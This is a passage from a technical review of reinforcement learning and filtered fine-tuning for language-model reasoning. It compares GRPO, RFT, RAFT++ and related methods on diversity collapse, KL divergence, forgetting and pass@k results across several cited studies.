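| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 2.04 |
| α = 0.98 | 69.8 | 83.5 | 1.88 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 1.64 |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 1.88 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 | 1.61 |
| α = 0.99 | 70.6 | 82.5 | 1.70 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 1.57 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 | 1.61 |
| α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 | 1.60 |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 | 1.69 |

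The overall pattern fits the theory. Moving from forward towards reverse KL raises pass@1 by about ten points and lowers pass@256 by about five. Small differences in pass@256 mean little, since one theorem changes the score by half a point. The neighbouring settings α = 0.96 and α = 0.97 differ by nine theorems, which is hard to explain except as noise.

The entropy column is more direct evidence about the distribution's shape. It covers failed proofs as well as successful ones, so entropy would probably fall somewhat even if training reached p* exactly. But that effect can't explain the gap between α = 0.96 and unpenalized GRPO, which have nearly the same pass@1 but entropies of 2.04 and 1.64, respectively. On one test problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, GRPO produced the same proof all 16 times.

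GRPO with β = 0.1 kept its coverage, so a penalty can protect variety in practice. But this run ended far from the optimum of its objective. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the objective as written multiplies the odds of success by exp(10), or about 22,000, so it would pass 99% of the time even on a theorem with a base pass rate of 0.005. The trained model passed 60.7% of the time on average. The penalty seems to have worked mainly by keeping the model close to where it started.

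Kruszewski and colleagues also note that their results don't show whether the choice of divergence matters because it changes the path training takes or because it changes which solution training favors. They suggest testing this by raising α gradually during training. If the final model's answers stayed varied, the path would be responsible, but if they became as narrow as those of a model trained at high α throughout, the favored solution would be responsible.

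### Longer training and other remedies

If the drift continues after accuracy levels off, longer training should reduce variety while barely improving accuracy. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found a pattern like this (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics for 20 epochs, with eight samples per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, the pass rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on validation problems stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 went from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

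They call this overtraining. A problem solved in one of eight samples has an estimated pass rate of 1/8, and at that rate 256 samples will almost certainly include a success. Further training on the problem can hardly improve its pass@256 but still sharpens the policy. By the end of the run, 64.3% of the training weight was on problems with at least seven successes in eight, up from 16.0%.

The fall in pass@256 is only indirect evidence of this sharpening, because pass@k on a single prompt depends only on leakage. Leakage must have risen on some test problems, presumably because all prompts share the same weights.

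Lochab and colleagues tried to stop the concentration by changing the target. Their method, UCPO, adds a penalty that pulls the policy towards giving every correct answer the same probability. It works by giving rarer correct samples more of the total advantage. These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | GRPO: pass@1 / pass@64 (%) | UCPO: pass@1 / pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
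| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO gained 3.5 to 4.8 points of pass@64 and lost about two points of pass@1 on the smallest model. It averaged 0.215, against 0.182 for GRPO, on a measure of how many equations in a correct solution appear in no other correct solution. Adding an entropy bonus to GRPO lowered its average to 0.154, so randomness in individual tokens evidently doesn't always lead to different solutions.

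An even distribution over correct answers differs only slightly from p* in the five-output example, but the difference could be enormous for long texts. There are far more odd, padded proofs than natural ones, so an exactly even distribution would put most of its probability on the odd ones. UCPO avoids this in practice because it reweights only answers that the model samples. Its results show that GRPO loses variety that training could have kept, but a high pass@64 doesn't show that UCPO's models are closer to p*.

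### RL's Razor

The work on diversity collapse seems to conflict with *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which argues that, of the many policies that solve a new task, RL tends towards those closest to the original model in KL divergence. Since p* is the perfectly accurate policy with the lowest KL from the base, this would mean that RL tends towards p*.

Their evidence comes mostly from forgetting, the loss of skills that training did not target. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. At similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO without a KL penalty (REINFORCE for the robot) reduced scores on unrelated benchmarks much less than supervised fine-tuning on other models' successful outputs did.

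To study the cause, they built a small task called ParityMNIST, in which a network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, each of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 is correct. They first trained a three-layer network on 500 images from this task and 500 from FashionMNIST, which asks for the type of clothing in an image. They then trained it further on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on FashionMNIST.

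On the parity images, forgetting depended closely on KL(base, π). A quadratic in KL(base, π), fitted to runs from all the training methods, explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL(π, base) and 80% for total variation distance. In the language-model runs, the quadratic in KL(base, π) explained 71%.

Supervised training did badly when its labels were arbitrary, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Shenfeld and colleagues then computed, for each image, the perfectly accurate label distribution with the lowest KL from the original network, which is p* in the terms used here. Training on labels sampled from it preserved more clothing accuracy than RL did. If RL had reached p*, it should have preserved just as much. RL therefore stopped short of p* even in a task simple enough to train to convergence.

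To find out what keeps RL close to the base model, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry questions:

| Objective | Source of samples | Uses incorrect samples? | KL from base at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Lower |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Current model | No | Lower |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed data from another model | No | Higher |
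| SimPO | Fixed data from other models | Yes | Higher |

SimPO trains a model to prefer correct responses to incorrect ones. The result suggests that fresh samples from the current model matter and that penalties for incorrect samples do not. But the offline methods used data that were both fixed and written by a different model, and either difference could explain the result. A comparison with RFT, whose data are fixed but come from the base policy, would have separated the two explanations.

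Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Retaining by Doing* on models with up to 8 billion parameters. One round of training on the initial model's own correct responses caused more forgetting than GRPO at similar accuracy. Drawing new responses at the start of each epoch removed most of the difference. GRPO also caused little forgetting without its KL penalty, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

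Chen, Razin and colleagues' one-round method and Shenfeld and colleagues' best labels both target p*, but the first caused more forgetting than RL and the second caused less. A likely reason is that the labels represent p* better than the sampled responses do. ParityMNIST has only ten possible outputs, so a small sample of labels represents the distribution well. A set of long responses is a tiny sample of p*, and a network can memorize it. The one-round method also needed a high learning rate to match RL's accuracy. A lower rate reduced forgetting but left the model less accurate than RL.

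They add that the link between forgetting and KL from the initial policy does not always hold in their experiments. The link may therefore be less general than the results on ParityMNIST suggest.

### The convergence theorem

Shenfeld and colleagues support their argument with a theorem about a finite set of outputs and a pass/fail reward. It treats policy-gradient training as exact expert iteration, in which each round conditions the current policy on success and fits the network to the result. The theorem says that the loop converges to the perfectly accurate policy, among those the network can represent, with the lowest KL(π, base). It assumes that:

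- the representable policies form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term;
- every one of them gives every output some probability;
- at least one of them is always correct;
- each fit is exact, or the errors of all the fits add up to a finite total.

The second and third assumptions contradict each other if the verifier rejects any output, because a policy that gives every output some probability is sometimes wrong. Including policies that the family only approaches in the limit avoids the contradiction, but the conclusion can then fail.

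The earlier model chooses two binary tokens independently, and 00, 10 and 11 are acceptable. Starting from even odds, exact rounds raise the chance that the first token is 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, and lower the chance that the second token is 1 from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The loop converges to a policy that always writes 10, whose KL from the base is log 4, or 1.39. A policy that always starts with 1 and chooses the second token with even odds is also always correct, and its KL is only log 2, or 0.69.

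The allowance for inexact fits fails too. Suppose the first fit in the five-output example produces the lopsided policy and every later fit is exact. The total error is finite, at 0.91 nats, but every later round preserves the lopsided proportions.

The conclusion holds if the network can represent p* and fits it exactly, since one round is then enough. In policy-gradient RL, however, the target changes after every small step. In the five-output example, these steps lead the policy to a single answer even though it can represent every distribution.

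Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family, which may prevent exact convergence. They offer the theorem as an explanation of a bias in practical algorithms. The theorem does not establish that this bias exists, though it may still exist.

### Which KL each claim uses

Some of the apparent conflict disappears once the direction of each divergence is clear:

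| Claim | Divergence | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| RFT minimizes the forward KL | KL(p*, π) | Losing correct answers |
| Penalized RL minimizes a reverse KL | KL(π, p_β) | Leakage, when β is small |
| KL predicts forgetting | KL(base, π) | Losing outputs of the base model, right or wrong |
| RL converges to the KL-minimal solution | KL(π, base) | Favouring outputs that the base model finds unlikely |

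Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward KL" for KL(base, π), whereas Kruszewski and colleagues use it for KL(p*, π). Among policies with a given pass rate, KL(base, π) and KL(π, base) are both lowest when the policy keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers and among incorrect ones. The appendix to *RL's Razor* defines the best labels by minimizing KL(base, q) over perfectly accurate distributions q. This divergence is infinite for every such q, because q gives zero probability to incorrect outputs that the base model can produce. If q may instead put a small fixed probability on incorrect outputs, the minimizer approaches p* as that probability shrinks to zero.

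The two directions differ in how strongly they register lost variety. If the rejected outputs keep their relative proportions, then

KL(π, base) = B + V KL(π_A, p*),

KL(base, π) = B′ + Z KL(p*, π_A),

where B and B′ depend only on the pass rates before and after training. In the second line, the shape divergence counts only in proportion to Z, the base pass rate. On a prompt with Z = 0.01, a model could reduce the probability of most correct answers to a hundredth of their share under p*, and this would add less than 0.05 nats to KL(base, π). A low value of the measure that best predicts forgetting is therefore compatible with severe concentration on hard prompts.

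Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each side compares RL with. In the five-output example, policy-gradient training reaches a pass rate of 0.9 at a KL(π, base) of 0.41, close to the minimum of 0.37. A policy trained on labels that always give the first output would have a KL of 1.82. RL stays much closer to the base model than training on arbitrary labels does, as Shenfeld and colleagues observed. At a pass rate of 0.999, RL's KL is almost twice the minimum and one answer has 94% of the probability, which is the collapse that Lochab and colleagues describe.

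In both accounts, RL is biased towards answers that are already likely under the base model, which keeps the trained model near the base but also makes it neglect less likely correct answers. The accounts conflict about the endpoint, and the five-output calculation and the ParityMNIST result both count against the claim that unpenalized RL converges to p*. Experiments may have given different impressions because they trained for different lengths of time. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models with RL for one epoch, whereas Chen, Zheng and colleagues recorded the fall in pass@256 between epochs 5 and 20.

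## Filtered training and policy-gradient RL on the same prompts

Filtering and policy-gradient RL have the same expected update at the moment of sampling, so any difference in their results must come from practical choices, such as how often the developer draws new samples and how the update uses failed ones. Several groups have trained one model both ways on the same prompts, and their results range from RL doing much better to filtering doing much better.

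### Fresh samples from 860,000 problems

Xiong and colleagues made the comparison on about 860,000 mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They tuned the batch size and learning rate for every method. RAFT++ is their name for RAFT with importance ratios and clipping. Iterative DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The scores are percentages of correct answers over three benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem at temperature 1:

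| Method | Learns from failed samples? | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models. On Qwen, adding importance-sampling ratios and clipping to RAFT gained 3.8 points, the same as the gap between PPO and GRPO. Implementation details therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between filtering and RL.

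RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed down and fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how random the model's token choices are, also dropped much faster. Xiong and colleagues think the model stopped exploring. To test this on Llama, they let a token's probability rise by 28% instead of 20% before clipping took effect. Entropy became more stable, and late performance improved.

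Experiments on the Llama model also tested which parts of GRPO account for its advantage over REINFORCE. Dropping every prompt on which all four samples failed gave the largest gain. Dropping prompts on which all four passed did little by itself, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation added little more. Reinforce-Rej drops both kinds of prompt.

The harm from prompts whose samples are all wrong depends on the rewards. With rewards of 1 and 0, such a prompt contributes nothing, so RAFT ignores it. With rewards of 1 and −1, the update lowers the probability of all four samples. The average update has the same direction in both cases, but it is much noisier on hard prompts with rewards of 1 and −1. At a pass rate of 0.01, 96% of groups of four contain no success. If all samples have gradients of similar size, dropping those groups under rewards of 1 and −1 removes about 96% of the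 update's variance but only about half of its average.

Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives zero weight to prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong. In the same experiments, however, it didn't improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point, which doesn't fit this account.

### One hundred prompts and a single draw

Chaudhry compared the methods with far less data. In his synthetic problems, the model starts with a range of integers, such as 3 to 51, applies steps such as keeping the even numbers and squaring them, and computes a result such as the median. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of prompts: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 of those mixed prompts that the base model answered correctly in one to seven of eight samples.

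RFT used 192 samples per prompt, all drawn from the base model before training. GRPO drew eight samples for each of eight prompts at each of its 300 steps, for a total of 19,200. RFT had the same total on the easy and mixed sets, but only 14,016 samples on the curated set. Chaudhry wrote down his main hypotheses and success criterion before training, and ran each method three times per prompt set. He chose RFT's settings from 27 trial runs but used a single GRPO recipe from earlier work, so a GRPO lead is unlikely to be due to poor tuning of RFT.

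The first two columns below cover 300 test problems, with greedy decoding and with random sampling at temperature 1. The last column covers the first 100 of these.

| Training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Greedy outputs cut off (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 42.5 | 4.3 | 98.0 |
| RFT, easy | 65.9 | 53.5 | 2.4 | 94.0 |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 | 2.0 | 96.3 |
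| RFT, curated | 66.9 | 51.2 | 3.1 | 95.3 |
| Iterated RFT, curated | 70.1 | 58.5 | 1.6 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3 | 70.1 | 3.0 | 95.7 |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 | 8.7 | 96.3 |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8 | 76.3 | 7.6 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7 | 33.6 | 4.7 | 91.0 |
| GRPO, format reward | 63.7 | 60.3 | 1.0 | 94.0 |

In greedy accuracy, Chaudhry's main measure, GRPO led by 8.4 points on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set. In sampled accuracy, which is closer to what Xiong and colleagues measured, it led by 17 to 25 points.

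Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the 100 hard test problems, the base model scored 29.0%, the RFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%. This fits the RFT data for the mixed set, where easier prompts supplied over 90% of the examples. Chaudhry had predicted that RFT would recover most of GRPO's advantage if it trained only on the curated prompts, but it scored 2.7 points lower than when it trained on the mixed set. Curation removes the easiest and hardest prompts, but the remaining easy ones still supply the most examples, so the result does not rule out this imbalance as a cause of RFT's lower scores.

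Two control runs on the mixed set, each done once, replaced the correctness reward with a random reward or a format reward. The random reward made the model worse. The format reward, given for stating an explicit answer within the length limit, right or wrong, raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%, higher than that of any one-round RFT model. The base model stated its answer explicitly in 77% of samples, the RFT models in 82–85%, and the format-reward model in 99%. RFT's gain in sampled accuracy may therefore have come largely from better formatting.

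GRPO models wrote longer outputs and hit the limit of 4,352 tokens more often, and Chaudhry marked every truncated output wrong. GRPO still leads by 6.0 to 7.8 points if we count every truncated RFT output as right and keep GRPO's as wrong. On a separate set of harder problems, the limit cut off 20–55% of GRPO's outputs, too many for Chaudhry to draw a conclusion. He later doubled the limit for the curated models, and GRPO then led by 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one.

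Three rounds of iterated RFT on the curated prompts recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The share is almost the same for sampled accuracy, at 7.3 of 25.1 points. The 30% is a rough figure because the iterated runs also had about 18% more training examples and updates, and re-evaluating a model on another machine could change greedy accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

Chaudhry limits his conclusion to this RFT recipe at this budget. He tested one synthetic task and one base model, and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). All the RFT runs shared one set of base-model samples, so the variation between them understates the uncertainty.

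### Learning only from successes or only from failures

*NFT* (2025) attributes most of the gap between RL and RFT with fresh samples to RFT's inability to learn from failed samples. It presents a supervised method that also learns from failures and matches or beats GRPO.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two kinds of sample. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, drawing eight new samples per problem for each batch. One run only raised the probability of correct samples, and another only lowered the probability of incorrect ones. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent:

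| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Correct samples only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Incorrect samples only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Both, correct samples at one-tenth weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

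Training on correct samples alone matched GRPO's average pass@1 over the three benchmarks, 49.4%, but gave a lower pass@256 on each. Training on incorrect samples alone came within about a point of that average and kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level. AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes its pass@256 by 3.3 points.

In principle, the first two runs have the same objective. One maximizes the total probability of correct outputs and the other minimizes the total probability of incorrect ones, which is equivalent because the two totals add up to one. With fresh samples, their average updates are identical, so the different results must come from sampling noise and from making several updates on each batch.

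The noise differs most on problems the model almost always solves. At a pass rate of 0.95, a group of eight contains no failures 66% of the time. In those groups, training on failures changes nothing, while training on successes still causes the sampling drift described earlier. The entropy measurements fit this explanation. Entropy fell quickly with correct samples alone, stayed near the base model's level with incorrect samples alone, and fell more gradually with PPO and GRPO.

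Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its extended-reasoning ("thinking") mode turned off. GRPO and training on failures both reached about 94% on MATH, close to the 94.5% the model scores with thinking on. Training on successes did not improve the score, so it failed to bring out an ability the model already had.

Failures alone are not always enough, however. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, ran similar tests on GSM8K and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For two Qwen2.5 base models, test accuracy in percent was:

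| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct samples only | 51.7 | 75.0 | 44.0 | 53.6 |
| Incorrect samples only | 55.3 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 55.7 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 65.9 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 78.2 | 37.7 | 71.4 |

On Countdown, both models initially scored below 0.1%, and learning what to avoid did not lead them to correct answers. Their low starting scores can't fully explain this, since the smaller model started at 0.07% on GSM8K and still learned from failures there. It may have already known how to solve the GSM8K problems and needed only to learn the expected format.

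Samineni and colleagues argue that GRPO reduces to filtered supervised fine-tuning, because it rewards only the finished output and spreads that reward evenly over the tokens. But the version of fine-tuning that matches GRPO also lowers the probability of failed samples, which makes it closer to REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 than to RFT. On GSM8K, it scored 83.7% against GRPO's 82.4% with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 91.5% against 92.1% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These results suggest that GRPO's exact weights for successes and failures matter little. There is less support for leaving failures out, which lowered the score of the larger Countdown model by 12 points.

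The paper also suggests that GRPO's outputs are longer because standard GRPO divides a sample's advantage by its length, which gives a long failure a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Chaudhry's version doesn't do this, yet his GRPO models still wrote longer outputs, so something else must contribute.

### Expert iteration against PPO

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch and then trained them on GSM8K. For expert iteration, they drew 64 solutions per problem, kept the distinct correct ones and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. One model with 150 million parameters scored below 45% on the test after three rounds of expert iteration, but reached 60% with PPO. Expert iteration also trailed PPO with other pretraining data, even when the number of training examples was similar. Most of the learning rates they tried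 in the first round changed the score by only a point or two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that restarting from the pretrained model in every round slowed the change in the model's behaviour.

An older comparison, by Havrilla and colleagues in 2024, had the opposite result. They tested expert iteration and PPO on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On GSM8K, after initial training on worked solutions, expert iteration scored 48% and 53%, while PPO with the same pass/fail reward scored 44% and 51%. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, without any worked solutions, expert iteration scored 58% and 69%, while PPO scored 44% and 51%. PPO was ahead only on GSM8K without worked solutions, by one point at each size.

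In the runs with worked solutions, expert iteration used about ten times as many samples as PPO, although both took about a day to train. Without worked solutions, reducing expert iteration's samples from 96 per question to four lowered accuracy by only a few points. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that neither method explored far beyond what the pretrained model could already produce, which left PPO little chance to benefit from its more frequent sampling. They also found PPO fragile. For example, the model collapsed after about a hundred updates without a KL penalty of about 0.05. Later RL recipes might have done better on the same task.

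### Testable explanations for the disagreement

The studies differ in several ways. In the last column below, a negative number means RL did better. The RL method is GRPO in the first five rows and PPO in the last two.

| Study | Training prompts | New samples for filtering | Each round starts from | Filtering minus RL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ | 860,000 | Every batch | Current model | −0.2 and −0.8 |
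| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | 7,500 | Every batch | Current model | −2.2 to +1.3 |
| Samineni and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | 7,500 or 8,000 | Throughout training | Current model | −17.9 to +6.3 |
| Chaudhry, one round | 73 or 100 | Once | Base model | −10.9 to −8.4 |
| Chaudhry, iterated | 73 | Three rounds | Previous round | −7.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 7,500 | Three rounds | Pretrained model | Below −15 |
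| Havrilla and colleagues, GSM8K | About 7,500 | Two or five rounds | Pretrained model | −1 to +4 |

Sampling frequency is a likely factor in GRPO's lead. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, distinguishes RFT, which samples from a fixed model, from Online RFT, which samples from the current one. Chaudhry's three rounds closed some of the gap, but he notes that he did not test filtering with new samples at every step. Running that test on his 73 prompts would show how much of the remaining gap comes from stale samples.

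The number of prompts probably also matters, because it determines how often a model trains on the same text. At 1,024 prompts per round, Xiong and colleagues would have needed about 840 rounds to go through their problems once. Chaudhry's RFT models trained on the same outputs for four or eight passes. His GRPO models trained on each of the 100 prompts about 24 times, but with new outputs each time. Sampling once from thousands of prompts would separate the effect of repetition from that of stale samples.

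The evidence conflicts on whether restarting from the pretrained model in each round helps. Havrilla and colleagues considered it crucial for good performance, whereas Zhao and colleagues suspect that it held their models back. The amount of training per round may explain the difference. A restarted model has to relearn everything in each round, and Zhao and colleagues gave it only two passes over the data. Havrilla and colleagues used the settings of their initial fine-tuning, which made four passes, and kept the data from earlier rounds. Comparing training with and without restarts, using longer rounds, would test this explanation.

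Discarding failed samples doesn't always produce a ten-point gap, since RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO without them. In Samineni and colleagues' Countdown experiments, adding failed samples raised the larger model's accuracy by 12 points but lowered the smaller model's by 6.

The difference between RAFT and RAFT++ suggests that tuning could account for gaps of a few points. In Chaudhry's experiment, tuning favoured the method that performed worse.

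### Distance from p* on unseen problems

The base model's pass@64 gives a lower bound on the accuracy of the success-conditioned policy, p*. This helps show how close each method comes to p*, which comparing the methods only with each other doesn't. In Chaudhry's test, 64 samples from the base model included a correct answer on 98 of the first 100 problems. p* always answers correctly on any problem the base model can solve at all, so a single sample from p* would be correct on at least about 98% of them.

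Single samples from the trained models were correct far less often on the full set of 300 problems, at 51–54% after one round of RFT and 70–77% after GRPO. The first 100 problems may not be representative, but the base model's pass@8 on them was only 80.3%, so they include some hard ones. If p* is close to 100% on the full set, then RFT eliminated 15–21% of the base model's leakage and GRPO eliminated 48–60%. With a verifier, best-of-8 from the base model would score 80.3% on the first 100 problems, higher than any trained model's single-sample accuracy on the full set.

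Because −log is convex, the leakage term of the forward KL divergence, averaged over problems, is at least −log of the average accuracy. From the same figures, this lower bound is 0.86 nats for the base model, 0.61 for RFT on the mixed prompts and 0.26 for GRPO on the same prompts. The true averages could be much higher if a few problems have pass rates near zero.

Zhu and colleagues' results show a similar shortfall. On MATH, p* would score at least about 97%, but no trained model exceeded 77%. On AMC 2023, the figures are 100% and 63%, and on AIME 2025 they are 47% and 12%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and the model had 256 attempts, so the 47% probably includes some lucky guesses, which p* would also include.

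The models did not train on any of these problems. The p* for each problem depends on how the base model behaves on that problem, whereas the trained network has to generalize from other problems. The shortfall therefore combines imperfect learning on the training prompts with imperfect transfer to new ones.

GRPO's higher accuracy means less leakage on average, but accuracy doesn't measure how well a method preserves the base model's proportions among correct answers. The untrained model has the lowest accuracy apart from the random-reward run, yet its shape divergence is exactly zero. In Lochab and colleagues' toy environment, GRPO remained accurate even as it collapsed onto a single answer.

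The difference between greedy and sampled accuracy doesn't settle the question either. In Chaudhry's experiment, greedy decoding beat sampling by 24.8 points for the base model, 15.2 for RFT on the mixed prompts and only 1.7 for GRPO. p* would have no gap on problems the base model can solve, but a policy that always gave the same answer to a given problem would also have no gap.

RAFT++ and Zhu and colleagues' training on correct samples both lost entropy faster than GRPO did. Both kept sampling from the current model, so the base model was no longer part of their target after the first update. A single round of RFT does target p*, so Chaudhry's one-round RFT is the better test of whether filtering preserves the base model's proportions more closely than GRPO does. He has released the trained weights, so anyone could use the method described earlier to estimate the shape divergence of the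 RFT and GRPO models on the test problems.

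## Whether RL reaches answers that filtering could not supply

Filtering can train a network only on correct answers that appear in its samples. If RL taught a network answers that the base policy cannot produce, filtering could not supply them with any number of samples. The trained policy would also differ from p*, which gives those answers zero probability.

A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so filtering could in principle supply almost any answer that RL reaches. On a prompt with a pass rate of one in a billion, p* is still defined and always correct, and an RL-trained policy that solves the prompt half the time may well be closer to p* than the base policy is. But filtering would need about a billion samples to find one correct answer. The practical question is therefore whether RL reaches correct answers that are too rare for filtering to find.

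### What 512 failures can show

Researchers usually look for new abilities by comparing pass@k before and after training, with k in the hundreds. This comparison can miss answers that the base model produces rarely, so training may not have added an ability even if the trained model solves problems that the base model fails in every sample. An output with a base probability of one in a million has only about a 0.05% chance of appearing at least once in 512 samples. The chance is about 5% for a base probability of one in 10,000 and 40% for one in 1,000. After 512 failures on a problem, one can say with 95% confidence only that the base model's pass rate on it is below about 0.6%.

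Sampling settings can also hide solutions that the base policy could produce. Many evaluations lower the temperature to 0.6 and, like the reranking recipe described earlier, draw only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside that set then has a pass rate of zero.

Lucky guesses have the opposite effect, making the base model look more capable than it is at large k.

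### Base models catch up at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against the claim that RL gives models new abilities. It compares base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, most of them trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and were sampled at temperature 0.6 with the 95% cut-off.

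The RL models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at k in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The RL models could still have solved some problems that the base models did not, so Yue and colleagues also compared the results problem by problem. On AIME 2024, the base model solved almost every problem that the RL model solved.

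Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of samples. For the base model, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL model. The same crossover appeared on programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

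They also trained one model with six RL algorithms. On held-out problems, the RL models' pass@1 was 43 to 44 points below the base model's pass@256. All six therefore fell at least that far short of p*, a larger gap than in Chaudhry's counting task.

Two models can solve the same problems with different solutions, so Yue and colleagues measured how much probability the base model assigned to the RL model's responses. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. On two AIME problems, the RL responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they were fairly typical of the base model.

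Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity, which averages over tokens, can hide a rare but decisive step. In a 1,000-token response, replacing a token of probability 1 with a one-in-a-million token raises perplexity by only 1.4% but makes the response a million times less likely.

### Replies to the large-k results

Yuan, Chen and colleagues object in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a blog post on their own experiments, that the gap closes only on tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k. RL has little room to show anything new on such tasks. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary RL runs include tasks where the base model has a low pass@k.

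Other replies concern how researchers score and train the models. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite work that found gains when the score covers the reasoning as well as the answer, and other work that found gains after longer training. In their own ordinary RL runs, average pass@256 fell by 0.5 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, which is consistent with the findings of Yue and colleagues.

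Cai and colleagues then added help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they selected ten problems that the current model solved only after many attempts and ten that it failed in all 256 tries. They fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran GRPO on problems chosen by difficulty. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. This gain suggests that a lack of first successes had limited RL, but it doesn't show that RL can find such solutions alone, because the teacher supplied them. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested.

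### Which tokens RL changes

Comparing models token by token avoids the averaging problem. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. At each token in their responses to AIME problems, it compares the RL-trained model's next-token distribution with the base model's. One version was trained with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe, and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further before clipping takes effect.

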